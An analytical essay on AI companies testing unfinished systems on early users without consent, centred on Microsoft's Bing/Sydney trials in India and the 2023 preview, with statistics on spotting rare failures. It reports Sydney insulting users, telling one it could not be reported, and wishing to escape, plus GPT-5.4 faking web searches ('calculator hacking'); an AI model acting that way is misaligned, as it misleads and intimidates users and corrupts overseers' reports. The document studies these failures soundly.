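# Using early public users to test AI systems without their consent

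## How early users come to test AI systems

Companies that develop AI systems often let part of the public use a version they know is unfinished, watch what goes wrong, and fix the system while people are using it. Snapchat, the messaging app, did this in early 2023 with a chatbot called My AI. Within six weeks of releasing it, the company had reviewed early conversations to see which protections were working and which needed strengthening. According to the Axios article *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge*, the company put the share of unwanted replies at 0.01%. These included references to violence, drugs or child sexual abuse, and most often the bot had repeated inappropriate words from a user's question. Companies learn what to fix both from people who try to make chatbots misbehave and from people who find a weakness by accident.

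Much of this testing happens through a limited release, when the developer makes an AI system available only to some users (those on a waitlist, in a preview, in one country or at selected organisations) before releasing it generally. An early user is a member of the public who uses the system during that period. The developer is testing both the product and its safeguards, which are any measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour by the system, such as training, filters, permissions or monitoring. The system can also affect bystanders, who do not use it and so cannot agree to the test, such as a person who sends an email that an AI agent reads and answers on the recipient's behalf.

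A developer decides both who can use a system and how much of it they get. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls the first choice "gating" and separates it from the technical form of access, which ranges from a chat window on the developer's own servers to a file that anyone can download. The form matters a good deal for testing because a developer can track what people do and withdraw access only while the model stays on its own servers. Once people hold the model itself, it can also spread beyond the users the developer chose. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form first, but the model was circulating 12 days later.

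Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can fix the failure. Informed consent means agreeing freely after being told about, and understanding, the purpose, the risks and the right to withdraw. Early users often do some of the work of red teaming, and the question is how close they come to consenting to it.

### Five levels of agreement

A user's level of agreement is that person's place on a scale of five.

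1. Unaware: a customer types a complaint into a shop's help window, not knowing that a language model on trial writes the answers.
2. Covered only by terms of service: someone clicks "accept" on conditions that let the company study conversations, and reads none of them.
3. Told: someone opens ChatGPT in November 2022 after seeing the launch announcement, preserved on the weblog of the programmer Simon Willison, with its warning of "a lot of limitations".
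4. Volunteered after being told: a subscriber joins the waitlist for Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, having read the company's warning that web pages can hide instructions to the agent.
5. Volunteered and paid: a security specialist signs a contract to spend two weeks attacking a model before launch.

The level of consent can differ among users of the same release. Someone who followed a friend's link to ChatGPT without seeing the announcement was covered only by the terms of service, even if another user who joined the same day had read it. Volunteering does not guarantee informed consent either, because a warning can describe the risks without saying that the company is studying what goes wrong. The scale does not cover bystanders.

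Red teamers knowingly agree to test a system, which early users usually do not. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a formal pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and safeguards. The protocols cover the scope of the work, secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication of results. An early user, by contrast, has typically asked for a product that comes with whatever testing happens, and can refuse the test only by giving up the product. When a company builds a chatbot into an app that people already use, even that choice may be unclear.

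Red teamers are also trained to recognize failures and expect them, whereas an early user may simply believe a fluent false answer. Red teamers are generally paid, and early users' conversations are worth money too. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, that companies without a stream of user conversations spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on text that other firms generate and evaluate for them, and get worse data.

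Even a formal outside auditor may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they depend on the developer for early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, therefore proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would also widen the range of uses that testers try.

### Why developers release early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the reasoning for early release in a Twitter thread in February 2023, while Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was unsettling its first users. He wrote that "showing these tools to the world early, while still somewhat broken, is critical", because otherwise there would be too little input and too few attempts to get them right. He added that the tools at the time weren't very scary but that scary ones might not be far off, and that institutions needed time to work out what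 to do about them (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*).

In its strongest form, the argument for early release is that a developer can test only for failures its staff have thought of, and the public will use the system in ways they did not imagine. Some failures therefore stay hidden until release, however long the developer waits. Waiting also adds risk, because models keep getting more capable. A failure in a weak system may upset a user or embarrass the company, but one that first appears in a strong system could do far more damage, and by then people will have had no practice in dealing with such systems. On this view, it is better to find the failure early, among few people and on servers the developer can switch off, and to carry the repair into the next system.

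OpenAI has made versions of this argument for years. In June 2020, it began opening models to outside developers. It wrote that the risks of these models were still poorly understood and that its approach therefore stressed continuous iteration. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes planning in a vacuum difficult, and that people should work out what they want from the technology while the stakes are fairly low.

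OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest statement of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in steps and using the lessons of each step to make the next one safer. The company wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any task a human can) arriving in a single jump, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers could only rehearse for a single jump, whereas in a series they can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In December 2025, Altman called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and the industry standard in OpenAI's *Ten years*.

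There is good evidence that laboratory testing misses problems. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 after filtering, user studies and stress tests. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting offensive words and images because a group of users had found a weakness that the company had overlooked. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised, but still concluded in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that doing AI right means iterating "with many people and often in public forums". According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use of a model inside the company revealed failures that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and fixed the failures without involving the public as users.

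Real use does reveal new failures, which is a reason to let some people use a system before everyone does. This leaves open who those people should be and what the developer owes them. OpenAI itself expects that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

The other premise, that failures in today's system are informative about tomorrow's, depends on how similar the two systems are. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would stay that close together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports the policy for now but thinks it works only if the developer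 also uses it to find out when to stop. That condition seems right, because a company that uses failures only to improve the next release, and never as a reason to withhold it, is no longer testing whether the system is fit for release.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 account used one of its own models as the example of outdated thinking. It had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 and had held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Looking back, the company described this as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, the sort of thing one does when expecting a jump. (An earlier wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, was "disproportionate".)

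*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions of a language model over nine months, in order of size, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 1.5 billion. OpenAI was concerned that people could use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four research institutions that studied the model, some under signed legal agreements and some through a secure interface.

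Findings from outside researchers fed into OpenAI's decision to continue releasing GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next largest, so the final increase in size seemed to make little difference. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported no strong evidence of actual misuse so far. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, since six months into the release OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

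Miles Brundage, a co-author of that report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the new account within days of its publication. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that the caution had nothing to do with expecting AGI to arrive in a jump. In posts quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), he granted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but denied that this made it responsible given what people knew at the time.

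Brundage's account of the history is more convincing. He has a stake in it, but Solaiman and colleagues gave the same reasons in 2019 that OpenAI now gives for iterative deployment: they wanted to use findings from smaller models to make decisions about larger ones, and to give the public time to adapt. OpenAI has since moved partway towards his view. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Jack Clark, another co-author of the 2019 text, looked back on the episode in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, draws from that essay the lesson that people can be right about a coming danger and still have little chance of predicting its timing correctly.

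Brundage worried most about the burden of proof. Nolan reports that Brundage saw the document as setting up a standard under which people with concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and the company otherwise keeps shipping. This part of the dispute affects early users because, when critics must first show that a system is dangerous, early users often produce the evidence. They would have fewer failures left to find if the developer first had to show that the system was safe enough.

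OpenAI's practice in 2026 does not fully fit the permissive reading. In September it canceled the release of a new model, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This puts a burden on the developer for training, but not for release.

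Neither side said much about who did the testing. The partners who studied GPT-2's unreleased versions had negotiated the terms of their access, so they count as having "volunteered after being told". The general public received the smaller versions first, whereas with ChatGPT it got the new system itself. GPT-2's release is therefore a poor precedent for testing on people who haven't agreed, even though iterative deployment may well have grown out of it.

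### Releases with several purposes

Companies almost always have other reasons for releasing a system besides learning from its failures. Sarah Bird, of Microsoft's responsible AI team, told Mims that the company's leaders felt "enormous urgency" to bring the new Bing to market first, and also that Microsoft was unusually well placed to get feedback from users around the world. According to a Forbes account that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT in favour of more specialised products, then revived it when those failed to catch on internally and rival tools were taking off. OpenAI was also under financial pressure. TechCrunch noted that in early 2025 the company was losing billions of dollars a year, and that Altman had said it would bring some releases forward to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek.

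Companies can also limit a release for reasons unrelated to finding failures. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the request of the US government. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Companies also cap user numbers because they are short of computing power. A waitlist alone is therefore weak evidence that the people on it are testing anything.

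What the developer said and built before launch is better evidence. An advance statement that the company wants to learn from failures is close to decisive, and Altman's remark about showing tools while they are still "somewhat broken" states this as a general policy. Remarks made after a failure becomes known deserve less weight. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said that the new Bing's strange behaviour would have been "impossible to discover in the lab", but he was speaking to a journalist who had been unsettled by a long conversation with the chatbot the night before, according to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023).

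Where no such statement exists, a company's preparations can serve as evidence instead, such as logs that record failures, a button for reporting them, staff assigned to sort the reports, or a rule that the next group gets access only if failures among the current group stay below some level. Repairs alone are weaker evidence, since any company will fix a fault that reaches the newspapers. The evidence about Snapchat is stronger because the company had reviewed conversations systematically enough to calculate a rate and to say which guardrails were working. Users of My AI could have been doing the work of collecting failures even if that was not an important purpose of the product.

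## Finding out who was exposed and what they were told

A company's reasons for a limited release are hard to establish from outside, but what it did to the people it let in is easier to find out. Answering five questions should establish most of it.

1. Which system did people use, and which of its faults did the developer already know about?
2. Whom did the developer let in, and how many?
3. What did it tell them, and when?
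4. Could they refuse and keep the ordinary service?
5. What did it record, and who read the records?

The record of who was exposed and what they were told needs dates, because a warning published in the second week of a release came too late for people who joined in the first. For each fault, the useful dates are the day a user first reported it and the day the people running the release learned of it. If the gap is long, the developer was exposing people without learning much.

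It also helps to note whether each answer comes from a public record made at the time, from what insiders later told journalists, or from the company itself. All three kinds of evidence exist for the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and they don't agree. Microsoft tried the chatbot on users in India before it opened a much larger preview in February 2023.

### The tests in India

The best evidence is a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot turned rude after the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. When the user mentioned reporting it, it answered "You cannot report me to anyone" and added that nobody would believe the user. Willison (2023) quotes another reply from the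 thread: "I do not need or want your feedback."

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes the support agent who answered on the forum, asking "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" The agent apparently didn't know that Microsoft was trying out a chatbot. Another user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. According to Futurism, someone posted on 5 December that the chatbot had insisted Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation.

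The thread is probably not a hoax, though Mollman notes that Fortune had no way to confirm the replies. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suspected a hoax at first but decided that it wasn't one. The thread was posted on Microsoft's own forum with a November date, and its author used (and misspelled) a codename that Microsoft confirmed only the following February. The forum has since gone offline, though Willison added a note in July 2025 that an archived copy remains. This is a good reason to save such pages while they are still up.

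Microsoft gave its account in February 2023, after the name Sydney had surfaced in the American press. A spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. She said insights from those tests had helped to inform the new preview. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) adds, citing The Verge, that public tests inside Bing began in 2021 in a few countries. In its statement to Futurism, Microsoft said only that testing had begun "more than a year ago" and did not mention India.

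The words "earlier models" later came into dispute. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. By his account, the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. In the article as it first appeared, which the NZ Herald carried, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

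People believed the denial, or at least gave it weight. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed, since Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint. Microsoft then reversed itself and confirmed his allegations, according to the updated article, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) copied. In a second statement, Shaw said that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing "did run a small flight", the company's term for a test on a fraction of its users.

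Later reporting mostly concerns who at OpenAI knew. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which says Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. In April 2026 The New Yorker covered the episode again in an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of that investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and that the board member Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a meeting where Altman hadn't mentioned it. Madhyamam also says Microsoft confirmed the test only after The New Yorker published. This appears to be a mistake, because the updated New York Times article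 of 2024 already included the confirmation.

It is well established that Microsoft ran GPT-4 on some Indian users without the board's prior approval, because the company first denied it and then admitted it. The claim that this happened "without their knowledge" has less support. It comes from Madhyamam's summary, and neither Madhyamam nor the New York Times article describes what Indian users saw on their screens. The users very likely did not know that the model was GPT-4, since OpenAI had not yet released it and Microsoft could hardly have announced that people were trying it. It is less clear what they knew about the chatbot. The people who complained knew that it was an AI system, because they called it one, but they seem not to have known that it was being tested, since they wrote as customers with a broken product.

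On the scale of agreement, the Indian users belong at the second level at most, because they were covered only by terms of service. Those who didn't realise the answers came from a model being tested belong at the first. If an old screenshot showed a notice explaining the test, the users who saw that notice would belong at the third level, but there is no mention of one in these accounts.

Two of the five questions have no good answer for India. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how many people used the chatbot there. The only hint about the GPT-4 test is the phrase "a small flight", which could mean a few hundred people or, on a search engine of Bing's size, a great many. It is also unclear from the accounts whether users could turn the chatbot off and keep plain search. They could always close the chat, but that isn't much of a choice for someone who doesn't know they are part of a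 test.

There is more evidence of what Microsoft recorded. Roulston mentioned insights, which implies that the company collected and studied something. But Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining" and had drawn "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. His first statement is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account that reports of strange behaviour reached the safety board. Both men could have been describing what they knew if the reports went to the board and not to the people who ran the product, which would be a bad arrangement for a test.

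Twice, a Microsoft representative denied something about India and the company had to correct the record. Neither man was necessarily lying, since large companies run many experiments and a spokesman may not know about a small one. But this suggests that, for anyone reconstructing a release, an admission that embarrasses the company is much stronger evidence than a quick denial.

The missing approval matters for the users as well as for relations between the two companies. In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021, and that models above certain capability thresholds triggered a review before their "first release or downstream deployment". A trial of GPT-4 on the Indian public should, by Microsoft's description, have gone to the board first. The description also seems inconsistent with Shaw's remark that a "predecessor"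 of the board had approved the GPT-4 technology in early 2023. A safety review isn't consent, but if a company tells its users nothing, they can't protect themselves, and the review is most of the protection they have.

### The February 2023 preview

The second release is much better documented, largely because Microsoft wanted people to know about it. In early February 2023 the company announced a new Bing with a built-in chatbot and let people in from a waitlist. Silicon Republic reported that, by Microsoft's count, millions were on the list. It also reported that Microsoft described the model only as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, among other models.

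Microsoft had tested this system before the preview. Its update for the summit describes extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, then many rounds of testing on the application itself, including by people who used it without trying to provoke it and looked for problems that arose anyway. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about building the early model into Bing and had specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The complaints from India were also on Microsoft's own forum, though the people responsible for the system may not have read them.

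Two weeks into the preview, on 22 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* announced that more than a million people in 169 countries had come off the waitlist. It also reported that 71% of testers had given the new search and answer features a thumbs up. That figure has little bearing on safety, because the disturbing replies came in chat, and a rare but severe failure would barely change an approval rating anyway.

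Some of those replies began over trivial things. Fortune (2023) described a screenshot in which a user asked when the new Avatar film was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it was due on 16 December 2022, a date then about two months in the past. In another exchange, the chatbot argued with a user that the year was still 2022. Its replies were far stranger in a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, in which it wrote that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

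After about a week, Microsoft published its own explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on what it had learned so far. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users would not run into it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft then capped sessions at five turns. Mollman found that the chatbot now politely refused to continue when asked about Sydney or its feelings.

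Microsoft had called the product a "preview" and put people on a waitlist, which were plain enough signs that it was unfinished. In a statement that Fortune (2023) printed on 15 February, a spokesperson also said the company expected the system to make mistakes during the preview, which was why feedback was "critical". The first-week post told users they were helping to test the product and thanked those who had pushed its limits, some of them in two-hour sessions. As far as is known, the Indian users were told much less.

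But the warning was about mistakes, which most people would take to mean wrong answers, such as a wrong film time. It would not have prepared them for a chatbot that insults them or tells them their marriage is unhappy. The clearest description of the risk came after people had already encountered it. Microsoft also did not say at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, as Matsakis points out, so nobody on the waitlist could look up how that test had gone.

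Microsoft was also late to tell users about its records of their conversations. Computing's *Microsoft staff can read Bing chatbot messages* reported that human reviewers could read what people typed to deal with "inappropriate behaviour", and that Microsoft said it protected users by removing personal information. Someone who shares private thoughts with a chatbot for two hours may still care that a stranger can read them. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees could access user conversations through chatbot*, Microsoft added two notes to its privacy statement saying that it collected data from its bots and that people could process it, but the preview was already open by then. In its April document on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) listed "purpose limitation and data minimization" under privacy. These principles are sensible, but people deciding in the first week whether to join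 needed the practical details.

People could easily decline to take part in the preview. Joining the waitlist was optional, and anyone who hadn't joined or was still waiting could keep searching with Bing as before.

On 22 February Microsoft also brought the chatbot to Skype, its calling and messaging service. A user with preview access could add it to a group conversation, where everyone would see its answers. The other members had not necessarily joined a waitlist or read any warning. They could ignore the chatbot or leave the group, but leaving is not a realistic way to decline when the group is a family planning a reunion, which was Microsoft's own example. These members were close to bystanders, though they could also ask the chatbot questions.

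People who joined the preview in its first days come near the fourth level of the scale, volunteered after being told, because they had volunteered and knew the product was unfinished. They fall short of it because they hadn't heard about the kind of failure that mattered, and only the terms of service covered the reading of their conversations. People who joined late in February fit the fourth level better. By then Roose's conversation had been on the front page of the New York Times, so anyone who followed the news knew what might happen, though little of that warning came from Microsoft.

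### Whether the larger release was needed

In its first-week post, Microsoft argued that it had to build this kind of product in the open with the community, and that "this can't be done solely in the lab". The Indian complaints are a good test of that claim because they show what a smaller release had already revealed.

Taken literally, they support Microsoft, because India was not a lab and a member of the public found the fault while using the product. The red teaming before the preview, however extensive, did not lead Microsoft to prevent it. Much the same had happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

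But the sentence was also meant to explain why a very large number of people were having these conversations in February, and that explanation is not convincing. The first complaint was about eleven weeks old when the preview opened. It described a chatbot that became hostile under mild provocation and dismissed every attempt to correct it, which is close to what Microsoft later called replies outside its "designed tone". The December complaint, in which the chatbot gave out-of-date facts and made an accusation against the user, looks a lot like the February argument over what year it was. Two of the preview's best-known failures had already occurred in India and been reported on a site that Microsoft ran.

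One possible reply from Microsoft is that the model had changed. If the November chatbot ran on one of Roulston's "earlier models", the company could reasonably have hoped that a newer and more capable one would behave better. It is not clear which model wrote those replies. The GPT-4 test also took place in India in 2022, and the reports of strange behaviour that Kokotajlo mentions would fit the thread, but none of the accounts connects the two. If it was the older model, the complaint would have been a lead to check on the new one. Someone at Microsoft could have done that in an afternoon, without involving the public, by typing the user's messages into the new system and continuing the conversation for twenty questions or so.

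A better reply is that a couple of forum posts can't show how often a fault occurs or what triggers it. This is true, and Microsoft did learn from the preview a rough threshold of 15 questions and two possible causes, which it used to design the cap. But according to Windows Central, the complaints from India already concerned long conversations. With that clue, a few employees with some spare time could probably have found the threshold, at least approximately.

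Microsoft's strongest case for testing on the public is that it learned how people would use the chatbot. It had not fully foreseen that they would treat a search engine's chatbot as entertainment or talk to it for two hours. The preview also showed that the system struggled with live sports scores and that people wanted it to book flights. These things are hard to learn in a lab. But Microsoft had learned them within a week, and it kept admitting people every day after that, passing a million and adding phones and Skype. The cap may well have made the expansion safe enough, but by then the company was growing a product, and it didn't need the extra users to find a fault it had already described in public.

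The February release was needed in one sense. If Parakhin's tweet was sincere, the people running the product did not know about the Indian complaints and learned of the failure only in February. The reporting rate, meaning the share of failures that reach the developer, had been so low that the earlier test did not alert them. A bigger release can make up for a low reporting rate because, with enough users, somebody will eventually complain publicly enough to be noticed. In this case it helped a great deal that one of them, Roose, wrote for the New York Times. Microsoft's chief technology officer responded to him, while a support agent asked the user in India, who had described much the same behaviour, whether the complaint was about Bing.

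*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that Microsoft and OpenAI test their products more cautiously in the lab before releasing them to the public. More lab testing would probably have helped with Bing if it had included long conversations. But Microsoft also failed to take a simpler step, which was to read what its first group of users had written before letting in the second.

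## Estimating what a limited release can reveal

How many people a developer has to admit before a failure shows up depends mainly on how rare the failure is. Let p be its failure rate, the share of conversations in which it occurs. Any one conversation goes by without the failure with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all go by without it with probability (1 − p)^n, as long as one conversation has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

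1 − (1 − p)^n

The claim that some things can't be found in a lab is based on how many conversations it takes to see a rare failure. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, fifty testers who hold 100 conversations each, or 5,000 in total, have about a 5% chance of seeing it at all. Bing's 2023 preview would have produced a million conversations if each user had chatted once. In that many conversations, the same failure would occur about ten times on average, and the chance of its never occurring would be below 1 in 20,000.

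Real failures occur at rates like these. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT use by having a language model grade about 700,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first two columns below list some of the failures and how often each occurred. The other two give the formula's results, counting replies instead of conversations.

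| Failure | Cases per 100,000 replies | Chance of at least one case in 5,000 replies | Expected cases in a million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 96% | 634 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 35.2 | 83% | 352 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 21% | 46 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 17% | 37 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The other three are content that OpenAI doesn't allow. A small in-house test would probably find the first two and miss the last two, though a harmful reply about self-harm matters much more than a faked search.

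A developer can also use the formula to interpret a test with no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 5,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. A rate of 0.06% means about 600 failures in a million conversations.

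A failure that occurs only once may also go unnoticed, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands looks like noise, especially if nobody has described that kind of failure before. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the smallest rate they could rule out with 700,000 replies was 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%. For a failure that nobody has thought of yet, 20 expected cases is a more sensible planning figure than three.

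The formula also overstates the chance that a small group of testers will see a failure, because each person tends to repeat the same habits. Suppose one person in a thousand has a habit that sets off the failure in one of every hundred of that person's conversations. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. If the fifty testers now hold 1,000 conversations each, the formula gives them a 39% chance of seeing the failure. But the chance that any of the fifty has the habit is only about 5%, and if none of them does, more conversations with the same testers won't reveal the failure. Finding such failures requires a wider range of people, which favours a public release, or at least a more varied group of testers.

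*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) likewise assigns each question its own probability of drawing out the failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. A tester can measure those probabilities by asking the same question many times, even if the first answer was harmless. The researchers did this with machine-written requests for dangerous information and extrapolated from the highest values. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A developer could make the same kind of rough forecast from a preview in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

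### The cost of a low reporting rate

The calculation so far assumes that the developer sees every failure. In a real release, the developer doesn't see most failures unless users report them. If a conversation fails with probability p and users report a fraction r of failures, each conversation produces a report with probability p × r, and a 95% chance of at least one report takes about 3/(p × r) conversations. On average, about 3/r failures will occur in that many conversations.

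If every failure gets reported, 3 failures must occur before the developer can be reasonably sure of hearing about one. If one in a hundred gets reported, it takes 300. These numbers don't depend on how rare the failure is. A rarer failure means a longer wait for a report, but the number of people hurt in the meantime depends on the reporting rate. With GPT-5.4's self-harm rate and a reporting rate of 1%, the developer would need about 8 million replies, some 300 of them harmful, to be reasonably sure of hearing about one.

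An r of 1% may be optimistic for a feedback button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant whose users had opted in to research. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times. They repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, with smaller numbers of complaints, dismissals and hasty replies. If all of these were failures, users reported 0.4% of them with the button, and 3/r is about 750. But people repeat requests for many reasons. If only the dislikes, the 199 complaints and the 187 dismissals were failures, users reported about 14% of them with the button, and 3/r is about 20. The true figure for dangerous failures could lie outside this range, since people might be quicker to report something that frightened them, or too embarrassed to report it.

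Professionals are no more likely to give feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant rated 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A participant interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) explained why they didn't give feedback, saying, "I just reprompt it, it's easier." Others stopped giving feedback once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice, so the worst sessions may produce the fewest reports.

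Some systems get much more feedback than this. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,637 conversations with a chatbot, 19% of which had at least one thumbs up or down. But users gave a thumbs down to only 2.2% of messages, mostly because the replies were nonsensical or off topic, and to just 0.1% for inappropriate content. So a high overall feedback rate doesn't guarantee a high reporting rate for the failures a safety team cares about.

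The developer can get more feedback by reading what people type. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public chatbot datasets and found feedback in users' own words in 454 of them in one and 485 in the other. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message and got a signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as often as from feedback buttons. If monitoring raised the reporting rate for serious failures by the same factor, from 1% to 13%, the number of failures before a likely report would drop from 300 to about 23.

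Monitoring also requires the company to process private conversations, which users ought to know, and it produces false alarms. When Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to tell liked replies from disliked ones, the best model recognised 61.5% of the disliked replies and wrongly flagged about 11% of the liked ones. Over a million conversations, that would be more than 100,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to find a few dozen real failures among them. Still, watching a small release closely seems clearly better than watching a large one carelessly, because fewer people are exposed for each thing learned.

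### A few attackers or a large crowd

A developer can also raise p by having red teamers look for failures that ordinary users would run into only by accident. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the difficult prompts about harassment, compared with 0.063% of its replies in ordinary use. For violence, the figures were 16.9% and 0.014%. By the formula, a 95% chance of seeing a harassment failure requires 13 difficult prompts or about 4,700 ordinary replies. For violence, it requires 17 difficult prompts or about 22,000 ordinary replies. One person could get through the 13 or 17 prompts in a morning.

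This works only for failures that someone thought to look for. On the same test, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, but in real use these failures occurred in 4.6 and 11.4 of every 100,000 replies, respectively. Extremist replies were more than five times as common as with GPT-5.2, the previous model the researchers studied, though neither model failed on any of the difficult extremism prompts.

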